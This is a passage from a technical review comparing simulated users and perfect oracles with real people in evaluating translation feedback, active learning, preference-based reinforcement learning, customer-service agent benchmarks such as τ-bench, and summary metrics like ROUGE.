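Kreutzer and colleagues attribute the difference to reliability. The university raters were fluent in both languages, had instructions and judged only the translation. On eBay, about two thirds of the titles had only one rating, so their ratings could not be averaged. The researchers also point out that their methods had worked on product titles with simulated feedback, which suggests that the shoppers' ratings caused the failure.

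This explanation is plausible, and the result with randomised ratings supports it. But the simulation on product titles was also easier because its feedback concerned translations by the model the researchers were trying to improve, while the shoppers had rated translations by eBay's production system. This mismatch could explain some of the difference between simulated and human feedback.

"Reliability" also covers two separate problems here. Careless shoppers would have made random errors, and more ratings per title would have helped. More ratings would not have helped if shoppers were rating the product, because they would only have measured the wrong thing more precisely. In a later overview, Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that research on learning from feedback may have to include studies of user interfaces, since the interface affects what people's answers mean.

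### Active learning with crowdworkers

Unlike the translation systems, which learned from a fixed set of ratings, active learning chooses its questions, and this makes it more exposed to human error. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this with real answers in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*. They hired crowdworkers to sort texts into categories, using three datasets of 3,000 texts each. Nine or ten people labelled each text, and they could enter 0 if they were unsure.

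Each algorithm started with 500 correctly labelled texts and requested labels for others over ten rounds. More accurate workers cost more, from 1 to 10 units per label, and each round had a budget of 100 units. When an algorithm chose a text and a worker, it received the label the worker had actually given. If the worker had entered 0, the algorithm discarded the text.

The researchers compared eight algorithms:

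- Four choose only the text and leave the worker to chance. One picks texts at random, one uses uncertainty sampling, and the other two (Coreset and BADGE) look for varied or representative texts.
- CEAL and ImpOr choose the text together with the best worker to label it.
- ActiveLab and Incremental can ask several workers about the same text.

No algorithm was consistently best. ActiveLab, Incremental and ImpOr led on news articles, and ActiveLab did better than the other two on consumer complaints. On film plots, Incremental came first and ImpOr came last. Incremental used its budget on checking, so it obtained only about four labels per round there, three of them correct, while ImpOr obtained about 28, of which 13 were correct. When workers make many mistakes, a few checked labels can be more useful than many unchecked ones.

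The counts of correct labels also fit the theoretical argument that uncertainty sampling attracts wrong answers.

| Dataset | Average accuracy of workers | Refusals | Correct labels with random questions | Correct labels with uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 74.1% | 3.4% | 71% | 66% |
| Consumer complaints | 78.6% | 7.9% | 72% | 67% |
| Film plots | 56.5% | 3.0% | 57% | 50% |

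On all three datasets, people labelled a smaller share of items correctly when uncertainty sampling chose the items than when they were chosen at random. A perfect annotator would have scored 100% with both methods. The differences were modest, at 5 to 7 percentage points, but uncertainty sampling is meant to get more out of each label. Totakura and colleagues report that it performed poorly on news articles, especially with larger budgets.

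Some of their other conclusions are less secure. They write that every method significantly beat random questions on the complaints, but their own test gives p = 0.47 for uncertainty sampling. They ran 84 such tests across the three datasets, each based on three runs, so about four would look significant by chance. The ranking on news articles may also be a poor measure of how well the algorithms handle mistakes. ImpOr ranked among the best there, although only 28% of the labels it obtained were correct. The classifier's accuracy stayed close to 89% throughout, evidently mostly because of the 500 correct labels it started with.

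### Refusals and shared mistakes

These workers seldom said when they didn't know the answer, although the theory of refusals assumes that annotators will. On film plots, they refused 3% of the time and were wrong about 40% of the time. Either they did not realise they were guessing or they preferred to give an answer anyway. In either case, an "I don't know" button would help much less than the theory suggests.

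The workers' mistakes were also far from independent. All ten workers mislabelled the same 89 of the 3,000 news articles. If each had made independent errors about a quarter of the time, the expected number of such articles would be well below one. One of the 89 was a report on currency traders' view of the dollar, which nine workers labelled "business" and the tenth labelled "sports". The official label is "world". Many readers would agree with the nine, so the official label may be wrong. Either way, asking more people would not have produced the answer that the researchers counted as correct.

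Totakura and colleagues also replaced the workers with ten machine-learning models, whose accuracy ranged from 56% to 83%. Active learning then did worse. ActiveLab's accuracy peaked at 88.3%, compared with over 89% when people did the labeling, and most algorithms' accuracy stayed level or fell as they collected more labels.

A likely reason is that the simulated annotators had learned from the same 500 texts as the classifier they were teaching, so they had little to add. Even a careless person knows things about business and sport that are not in those texts. The comparison is loose, because at least one algorithm started about 1.6 points lower in the runs with simulated annotators. Still, it suggests that an imperfect simulated user can understate performance. The study reports no run with a perfect annotator, so it does not measure how much such a run would have overstated performance.

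### A person and a classifier as annotators

Huijser and van Gemert (2017), in *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, made a more direct comparison on images. Their simulated annotator was a classifier trained on all the correct labels. They had the classifier and a person each answer ten questions, and measured the learner's accuracy after each answer. The score is the sum of these accuracies, so the maximum is 10 and guessing gives about 5.

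With ordinary labelling, the learner scored higher with the simulated annotator than with the person on all three datasets: 8.9 against 8.5 for handwritten digits, 6.3 against 5.7 for house numbers, and 8.7 against 8.1 for shoes and bags. On house numbers, the learner beat guessing by 1.3 with the simulated annotator, nearly twice the 0.7 with the person.

The researchers say the probable reason is that the simulated annotator and the learner were both support vector machines, a type of classifier, so the annotator's answers fitted the learner perfectly. A person sorts images by other criteria, which a support vector machine may be unable to reproduce exactly.

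Huijser and van Gemert tested a new kind of question, which shows a row of artificial images that gradually turn from one category into another, such as from a 0 into an 8. The annotator marks the point where the category changes. This method scored slightly higher than ordinary labelling with both the simulated and the human annotator, so the ranking of methods did not change. The difference was significant only for the handwritten digits.

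They also measured how much people's answers to such questions vary, then simulated errors of different sizes. For shoes and bags, ten people's marks differed from the average by about nine images, but the new method had already lost its advantage at a simulated error of five. Combining the two kinds of evidence is useful because a small human study indicates which simulated error level is realistic.

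### Human and scripted teachers

Experiments with simulated robots and video games provide the most comparisons between people and perfect oracles, which researchers in this field often call scripted teachers.

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips. Each comparison took 3 to 5 seconds, so an experiment took 30 minutes to 5 hours of their time. On some tasks, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the true reward. The paper suggests that people may provide a "better-shaped" reward, one that gives credit for useful steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it. A scripted teacher that follows the true reward cannot add this credit.

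Rewarding intermediate steps can also do harm. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) compared human and scripted teachers on Atari video games, with agents that also learned from demonstrations. Agents taught by people did better in only one game, Beamrider, and performed similarly in most of the others. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The paper attributes the worse results to people's attempts to reward intermediate steps, which taught the agents the wrong goal. Performance in Montezuma's Revenge was also highly sensitive to labelling errors.

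A scripted teacher can also favour one method over another. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, developed a reward model that estimates the utility of a clip as

$$U = \sum_t w_t\, r_t$$

Here r_t is the estimated reward at moment t, which can depend on everything in the clip so far, and w_t is the importance of that moment. Kim and colleagues compared this model with two simpler ones that weight every moment equally. The scripted teacher also weights every moment equally, so its answers match the simpler models' assumption, but people may pay more attention to a fall or a turn in the right direction.

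When people gave the feedback on four walking and hopping tasks, the two simpler models averaged 62 and 71 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. The new model averaged 84, as did an agent that received the true reward. With a scripted teacher, the new model still did well, but the simpler models did better than they had with people. Testing with only the scripted teacher would therefore have understated the new model's advantage on these tasks.

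Carelessness probably does not explain the difference, because the human teachers were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well. They still often disagreed with the scripted teacher. In a task where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, they could see which way the robot was heading, which the scripted teacher ignored. Many of these sensible answers would count as errors by the scripted teacher's standard. But people who have designed a reward model are not typical users, and their idea of good behaviour may suit the model unusually well.

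In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) found a case in which the scripted teacher led to a much worse result than people did. They combined Kim's reward model with two standard learning algorithms, IQL and CQL, and compared both with their own method, DPPO, which learns without a reward model. With human answers on six walking, running and hopping tasks, the average scores were 68 for IQL, 62 for CQL and 79 for DPPO.

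IQL and DPPO performed about as well with a scripted teacher as with human teachers, but CQL did far worse with the scripted one. DPPO still came first, so a researcher who used only the scripted teacher would have picked the same best method but greatly underestimated how well CQL learns from people. An and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they conclude that the two kinds of teacher have different characteristics and should not be treated as interchangeable.

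### Small samples and repeat runs

Trials with people test the claim that matters, that a system works when its users answer the questions, but most are too small to settle it. With seven readers, only a unanimous vote is significant at the 5% level. If 60% of all readers preferred a new system, a trial would need about 200 people to have a good chance of detecting that preference. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) warns that chance can mislead researchers who test with only a few people, and uses a synthetic oracle partly for this reason. Simulation reduces the role of chance because a program can answer as many questions as the researcher likes, but more runs do not make the simulated user more like a person.

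The choice of participants can also make a trial overstate performance. University students and researchers tend to read the instructions and concentrate for a few minutes, whereas the shoppers on eBay had no instructions and were busy with something else. A system that passes a university trial with real people may therefore fail with its intended users.

Researchers rarely repeat these trials, but An and colleagues partly did so. For four of their tasks, they used the human answers that Kim and colleagues had published, with the same reward model and learning algorithm (IQL).

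| Task and recorded data | Kim and colleagues | An and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 84.5 | 59.7 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.3 | 43.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 69.0 | 67.8 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 110.1 | 109.8 |

Two results matched closely, while the other two were 25 and 28 points lower. The human answers were identical, so the differences must come from the training. If a gap this large between a human and a scripted teacher is measured only once, it could also come from the training.

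Published answers from people allow such checks only if they cover every question that a new method might select. Totakura and colleagues met this condition by having workers label all 3,000 texts in advance. APRIL selects its questions from the approximately 12.5 million possible pairs of its 5,000 candidate summaries, so testing each new way of choosing questions requires new answers from people.

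## Comparisons of language-model users with people

Recorded answers are of little use for testing a conversation, because what a person writes next depends on the system's last message. Developers therefore test conversational agents, which are language models that look things up and take actions for a user, by having a second language model play the user. They give it a goal, such as returning a water bottle, and it improvises the rest. The language models in AlpacaFarm only had to choose between two answers. Simulated and real customers can both make more kinds of mistakes, such as giving the wrong order number, leaving out a condition or accepting something they never asked for.

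### How τ-bench works

In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao, Shinn and colleagues built a widely used test of customer-service agents, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A task goes like this:

1. A language model reads an instruction that the agent cannot see and writes the customer's first message.
2. The agent replies. Between messages it can search and change a database of orders or flights, and it has to follow the company's written policy.
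3. The conversation continues until the simulated customer ends it.
4. A program checks whether the database matches the single correct outcome, and whether the agent's messages contain the information the customer wanted. The task counts as a success only if both are true.

In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. In the instruction, she is also in debt, sad and "very brief". The agent succeeds if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else and mentions 54.04 and 41.64.

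This scoring works only if each instruction leads to one possible outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and reworded the instructions until they found no remaining ambiguity. The simulated customer therefore starts with a complete and consistent set of wishes, whereas a real customer may not have decided how they want their refund.

A program can also play the same customer as often as a researcher likes. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving the same task in all eight of eight attempts was about 25%. Measuring this consistency with people would take eight comparable customers for every task.

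*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, describes a newer telecom section in which the customer has tools too, and the agent has to explain how to use them. It also reports that some of the original tasks are still unsolvable, which lowers scores with both human and simulated customers.

### Customers in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave 18 of the retail tasks to about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person completed four tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers had first run the tasks five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the customer, and had picked three tasks at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%, so the average success rate with the simulated customer was 50% by design.

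With the American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The difference of five points is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel. On the tasks that the agent never solved in simulation, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people. On those it solved 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded in only 39.0%. Simulation underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. To keep such errors from cancelling, Seshadri and colleagues calculated

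$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

where the two values of s are the success rates at difficulty level i, and w is that level's share of the human conversations. For the American participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points.

How the researchers chose the tasks probably explains part of the underestimate. An agent that solves a task one time in five will fail all five runs a third of the time, so the agent was likely just unlucky on some of the "0%" tasks. The selection of tasks is a weaker explanation for the overestimate. The agent averaged 68% over all 115 retail tasks, so further simulated runs should, if anything, have raised its success rate on the 60% tasks. Still, each level has only three tasks, and one odd task could shift the result.

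The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to see who was at fault. In the failures with people, the customer alone was responsible for 62% and the agent alone for 24%. In the simulated failures, the shares were 40% and 49%. Combined with the overall failure rates, these shares suggest that customers' mistakes caused about a third of all conversations with people to fail, and about a fifth of the simulated ones. The agent's mistakes caused roughly 13% and 24% to fail. The averages are similar, but the problems behind them differ, so a developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too little time on helping confused customers.

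Participants may have made some of their mistakes because they had to relay someone else's wishes from an instruction sheet. A person returning their own water bottle is less likely to forget which one it was.

The agent's success also varied between groups of speakers. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Group | Calibration error (points) | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
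| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between speakers of Standard American English and speakers of African American Vernacular English was. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. A single simulated customer predicts 50% for everyone, which is about right on average for speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

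Scores can also depend on which language model plays the user. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The effect was smaller in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests agents that use apps on a person's behalf. There, an agent's scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points or less across different user models.

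### Thirty-one simulated customers and 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran all 165 tasks with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer, collected three human conversations for each task, and compared the results with those from 31 language models in the same role. The agent succeeded with people 63.6% of the time. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. A developer who tested the agent with that model would miss nearly two fifths of the failures that occur with people.

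The simulated customers were more cooperative and talkative than people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained a polite phrase, compared with 15%. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer replied with just "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later, when the agent needed to identify the order, wrote "I am not sure". GPT-4o played the same customer in full sentences and confirmed both the order number and the refund method. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

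Simulated customers also volunteered more information. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, included 4.8 order numbers, email addresses and similar details per message, compared with 2.6 for people. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found a similar pattern outside customer service. They compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones about travel, recipes, gifts and learning new skills. People tended to work out a plan step by step, while simulated users more often asked for the whole plan at once, except when choosing gifts.

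People pushed back more bluntly than simulated customers. When an agent opened the wrong flight reservation, one person just repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just said was for a different trip. GPT-4o suggested another approach in 19% of its messages, compared with 8% for people. The evidence that simulated customers show less frustration is weaker because it relies on counting particular words. On the 50-task subset, GPT-5-mini and the human participants both used emotional words in 1.3% of their messages.

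After each conversation, the participants filled in a survey, and language models rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the experience much more favorably than people did. On a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, its average rating was 1.1 points higher. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's. People's judgments of task success hardly matched the database check. They considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations that failed the check and in about two thirds of those that passed it. The benchmark's success rate is therefore a poor measure of whether customers felt they got what they wanted.

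The human success rate of 63.6% may be too high. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a language model to screen the human conversations and discarded those in which participants had not played their role or answered the survey carefully enough. Careless customers would probably have caused more failures, so the gap could be wider in practice.

But people also differ from one another. Success rates with two groups of participants differed by 8.1 points, on a calibration error similar to the one Seshadri and colleagues used. Success rates with GPT-4o as the user differed from those with people by 9.6 points, only slightly more, even though GPT-4o wrote so differently from people. Several other models did worse, including GPT-5.1 at 17.2 points.

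### Altered users and agent rankings

Both τ-bench studies tested people with only one agent, so they cannot show whether simulated and real customers would rank several agents in the same order. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied rankings directly in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, starting from real sessions in which people had worked with agents on websites, games and designs. One language model summarised each session as a profile of the user's goal, requirements and style, and another then played that user in a session with a new agent.

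The researchers altered these simulated users in ten ways and checked whether existing tests of simulator quality scored the altered versions lower than unaltered versions of the same sessions. One test comes from *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents. Its four annotators mistook the simulated developer for the real one 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Two others, SimulatorArena and VISTA, rate qualities such as writing style and consistency with the user's profile.

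| Alteration to the simulated user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | *SWE-Together* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Stays dissatisfied even with good work | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Approves broken work | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Stops early | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| States every requirement at the start | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Pursues a different goal | Missed | Detected | Missed |
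| Forgets requirements | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Writes in a different style | Detected | Missed | Detected |
| Switches language | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| Helps to debug the agent's work | Detected | Detected | Detected |

The behavioural measures from the study of 451 people missed all ten, though the researchers could apply them only to groups of sessions.

An alteration counted as "detected" if at least one of a test's several measures fell reliably, which is a lenient standard. When the simulated user forgot its requirements, the unaltered version did better in only slightly more than half of the pairs on the *SWE-Together* measure that fell. Some scores moved in the wrong direction. Groups of simulated users who approved broken work almost always scored higher on VISTA's measures, perhaps because a user who agrees to everything rarely contradicts its profile. People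 also found the alterations hard to spot. Raters who saw an altered and an unaltered conversation side by side identified the altered one 56% of the time, with half credit for "unsure".

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built a new set of measures that detected all ten alterations. They designed the measures after identifying these gaps, so a stricter test would use flaws they did not have in mind. Making simulated users stop early also improved some scores on these measures, because the unaltered ones talked for longer than real people did.

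A user who favoured one agent reduced the ranking's agreement with a reference ranking by 0.04 on Kendall's τ, and a user who could never be satisfied reduced it by 0.06. With nine agents, reversing one pair changes τ by 0.056, so both effects on the overall ranking are small, but the favoured agent's own score and rank could change substantially.

The simulators' rankings of agents were far from reliable even without alterations. The researchers compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, using nine agents. They based the reference ranking on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent. SimulatorArena's simulator agreed best with the reference, with a τ of 0.67, meaning it put 6 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order if there were no ties. The researchers' own simulator, which used Claude Sonnet 5, behaved more like real users but reached only 0.44, or 10 wrong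 pairs. Some of the misordered agents may be nearly equal, in which case their order matters little. But the same language model labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, and any bias it has could make the two rankings agree more than they should.

### Differences from the perfect oracle

A language-model customer makes a test easier in some of the same ways as a perfect oracle. It starts with a clear goal, gives detailed answers and does not get tired. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the τ-bench customer ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal, so the benchmark cannot account for people who give up. Allowing the customer to leave may not make it realistic enough. The same paper describes a Google study of clothes shopping in which simulated users were told to quit if they became too annoyed, but still differed from real shoppers.

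A perfect oracle always answers according to the utilities the researcher gave it, but a language model simulating a user can stray from its assigned goals. In one unaltered replay by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, the agent could not build a calling app, so the simulated user asked for a calculator, which the real person had never wanted. In another, the user had requested a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced image files and a second only wrote prompts for an image generator, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". A third simulated user, whose profile described a gamer with no coding background, told the agent which line of code to fix. UserLM-8B sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the customer-service agent.

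People make plenty of mistakes, but they would seldom make these. The errors can make an agent look better, as when a simulated user praises missing files, or worse, as when a simulated customer forgets its role. *ARGUS* (2026) describes how a simulated user can guide an agent to success by revealing its conditions too early or inventing missing details. A score with a perfect oracle can usually serve as an upper bound when people would face the same forced choices, but a score with a language-model user is not reliably an upper or lower bound.

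A perfect oracle also scores a summary the same way regardless of which system wrote it, whereas a language model may favour a particular system. None of the four earlier sets of measures detected this bias.

### Attempts to make simulated users more human

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. Seshadri and colleagues told their simulated customer to use polite phrases sparingly. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but it rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer a name and city from each country reduced the error by 7.9 points for India, left it almost unchanged for Nigeria and increased it by 8.6 for Kenya. The conversations contained no obvious cultural or linguistic differences, and the success rates for the three countries overlapped from run to run, so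 some of these changes could be due to chance.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried a more ambitious prompt on 50 tasks, instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Human-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite phrase | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
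| Messages that express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that suggest another approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |

The new prompt made the simulated customer less polite and less eager to volunteer information, as intended. But it also made the customer too uncertain, and success rates with the simulated customer were further from those with people than before. Making one trait more realistic can make the whole simulation less accurate.

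Another approach is to train a model on real users' messages. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that assistants perform substantially worse with such models, and treats this as evidence that cooperative simulated users hide weaknesses. A lower score could also mean that the model simulates people poorly. In the comparison with 451 people, the agent did worse with all four specialised models than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' limited ability to follow complicated instructions. On an overall index of resemblance to people, the specialised models scored between 47 and 67 out of 100. The best general-purpose model scored 76, and one group of people compared with another scored 93.

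A newer method, CUE, gave more encouraging results. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) trained a small model on about 170,000 conversations to represent a user's behaviour and style as a list of numbers, and to turn that list into instructions for any language model (*CUEing User Simulators*). The training compares what a real person wrote with what ordinary simulated users would have written, so that the instructions discourage the typical habits of language models. In a test against 483 human conversations from τ-bench, the simulator made fewer mistakes of its own with CUE than with other methods that give it a persona, and the agent's failures were closer in frequency and kind to those with real people.

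One of Kantharuban and Mueller's two tests could overstate CUE's performance, because CUE imitates a particular person using their completed conversation, which also reveals how the conversation turned out. Kantharuban and Mueller tried to remove such information but say they cannot guarantee that none remains. Their second test avoids this problem because new users are generated without using the conversations they have to match. They also found that the methods that sounded most human were not always the best at reproducing the agent's successes and failures.

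CUE learned from people's behaviour and style, without labels for failed tasks. The prompts likewise described human traits but did not specify how often a customer should misread a question or give the wrong order. The logistic noisy oracle for summaries models human error more simply, but Gao and colleagues set its error rate from the answers of 12 real readers. The 45 failures that Seshadri and colleagues traced to customers could similarly provide a starting point for setting error rates in simulated conversations, although they are too few to show how the rate varies from task to task.

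## Errors in the final scoring

People can make mistakes at two points in an experiment. If someone gives a wrong answer during training, the system learns the wrong thing and produces a worse summary. If someone misjudges the finished summary when scoring it, the summary stays the same but its score is wrong.

Suppose a new summariser would beat an old one on 80% of topics if its users answered every question correctly. Real users make mistakes, so it beats the old one on only 70%. People then compare the two systems' summaries and pick the worse one 20% of the time, which brings the observed win rate down to 62%. A researcher who compares the simulated 80% with the observed 62% might blame the users' answers for the whole 18-point drop, although they caused only 10 points of it. A learner that copes better with noise could win back some of those 10 points, but not the 8 lost to mistakes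 in the final comparison.

### When one metric does both jobs

Most of the summarisation simulations described earlier avoid this kind of judging error because a program computes the final score. But the program usually uses ROUGE, which also supplied the simulated user's answers. The overlap is clearest in P.V.S and Meyer's summariser, where the simulated user marks the same word pairs that ROUGE-2 later counts. The large gain on the German texts therefore shows that the system is good at collecting those word pairs, but not whether a reader would like the summary.

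To see what this circularity does, split the metric into two parts:

$$M = Q + B$$

Here Q is what readers want, and B is whatever else raises the metric M, such as repeating a name that the reference happens to use. A simulated user who answers according to M teaches the system to raise both, and the final score counts both as improvement, so the simulation overstates the benefit to readers by the gain in B. Real people's answers would mostly teach the system to raise Q. If a researcher then scored the result with M, the system could look worse than in simulation even if it served its users better. This may have happened on the Lennon topic, where readers' judgments differed from the ROUGE scores.

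Scoring with a different metric helps only if the two metrics have different weaknesses. Gao and colleagues also reported ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share and was not used in their simulated user's utility. On DUC'04, a hundred answers raised the neural version's ROUGE-1 by 9% and its ROUGE-L by 8%. These similar gains are weak confirmation, since both metrics count words shared with the same references.

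In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in machine translation and called it metric interference. Their system wrote 20 candidate translations of each sentence and used a metric to choose among them. They then scored the chosen translations with several metrics. The table gives results for English to Chinese with two neural metrics, COMET and BLEURT, and with chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters.

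| Metric that chose the translation | COMET score | BLEURT score | chrF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 43.45 |

Each metric gave its highest score to the translations chosen with it. Choosing translations with COMET raised the COMET score by more than a point, which would normally mean that people prefer the new translations more than 90% of the time, but the BLEURT and chrF scores fell. Pombal and colleagues compared COMET with human ratings on another test set and found that it overrated translations chosen with COMET there too. Metrics that correlate with COMET were also biased, though less so.

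A second experiment used metrics to select training data. Each metric again favoured the model trained on its own selection, but nearly all the metrics scored the models trained on selected data above one trained on random data. Interference therefore distorted the comparison between selection methods more than the comparison between selected and random data. The same could be true of interactive summarisers, whose gains over no interaction are often larger than the differences between methods.

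The robot benchmark by Lee and colleagues is circular in the same way, since it uses one reward formula both to answer the questions and to grade the agent. This matters less for tasks where the formula defines success, such as pressing a button with a robot arm, than for "good walking", where people might dislike a gait that earns a high reward.

### How well ROUGE matches readers

The harm from circularity depends on how much of ROUGE is Q and how much is B. Recent comparisons with human ratings suggest that the B part is large. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, tested 14 automatic metrics on seven datasets with more than 1,500 human-rated summaries. These are their rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between ROUGE-L and people's ratings on five of the datasets:

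| Texts | Accuracy | Coverage | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (SummEval) | .55 | .32 | .12 |
| Reddit posts | .24 | .28 | .09 |
| Scientific papers | .39 | .33 | – |
| Government reports | −.06 | .55 | – |
| Patents | .60 | .53 | – |

Coverage is the most relevant column, because the 12 readers in the APRIL study had to pick the summary with more important information. If there are no ties, a τ of .28 means that ROUGE-L and people put 64% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures for patents are higher, but none is statistically significant. The paper describes its evaluation as reference-free. If its ROUGE scores measure overlap with the source text, summaries that copy whole sentences would score well on both ROUGE and accuracy. These figures would then be a poor guide to ROUGE as the APRIL simulations use it.

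*References Matter* (2025) avoids that difficulty by comparing summaries with several human-written references. Three students rated summaries that four language models and people had written for 48 documents. ROUGE correlated weakly or not at all with the ratings of individual summaries. The correlation was somewhat higher on an older set of news summaries by weaker systems, and higher again when the researchers averaged each system's scores over many documents.

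A final score averages over dozens of topics, so many of ROUGE's errors cancel out. A simulated user, however, uses ROUGE to compare two summaries of the same articles, where it is least reliable. ROUGE may therefore be acceptable for final scoring but a poor substitute for a human reader.

Rankings based on ROUGE also depend on who wrote the reference. When the researchers ranked the same systems twice, each time with a different single reference per document, the two rankings correlated only very weakly to moderately on two of the three datasets. On the older news set, the usual version of ROUGE needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore, a neural metric, was with one. The third dataset, from DUC 2004, gave much more stable rankings, but its summaries are at most 75 characters long, so that stability may not carry over to the 100-word summaries that APRIL produces.

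People summarise the same text very differently. A human-written summary averaged only 25 to 29 out of 100 on ROUGE-L when scored against the other references. The students often rated the language models' summaries above the human ones, so matching a human reference is a doubtful goal for the best current systems. ROUGE still appeared in 79% of the recent summarisation papers the researchers surveyed.

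Some evidence favours ROUGE. *References Matter* cites earlier work showing that metrics match human judgements less closely as summaries improve, and many of APRIL's candidates are bad, because they are random selections of sentences. ROUGE can still separate a decent summary from a bad one, such as a list of radio programmes. It is most doubtful near the top of the ranking, where the final summary is chosen. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic metrics, cites a 2008 study that had already found a low correlation between ROUGE and human ratings for summaries of meetings.

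### How judging errors shrink a difference

Replacing ROUGE with human judges removes the circularity but brings back ordinary mistakes. Let w be the true win rate, the share of topics on which the new system's summary really is better, and let judges pick the wrong summary at rate e. The new system gets a vote when it is better and the judge is right, or when it is worse and the judge is wrong:

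$$w_{\text{obs}} = w(1-e) + (1-w)e = e + (1-2e)\,w$$

With a true win rate of 70% and 20% errors, the observed rate is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 62%. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what has happened to the lead:

$$w_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(w - \tfrac12\right)$$

The judges' errors shrink the lead over 50% from 20 points to 12. The number of judgments needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, so errors multiply it by about 1/(1 − 2e)², the same factor as for errors in feedback. A standard test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 47 judgments if the judges are always right and about 134 if they err 20% of the time, nearly three times as many.

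A researcher who knows the error rate e can calculate the true win rate from the observed one. If e is 0.2 and the observed win rate is 62%, the true rate is (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6 = 70%. But the correction also magnifies chance variation, as it does with flipped preference labels, so the study still needs the extra judgments.

### When judging errors change the order

Suppose several systems are each compared with the same rival, and judges err at the same rate on all of them, less than half the time. Given enough judgments, the observed win rates still put the systems in the right order, but the gaps between them are smaller than the true ones. The order can reverse only if the errors benefit one system more than another.

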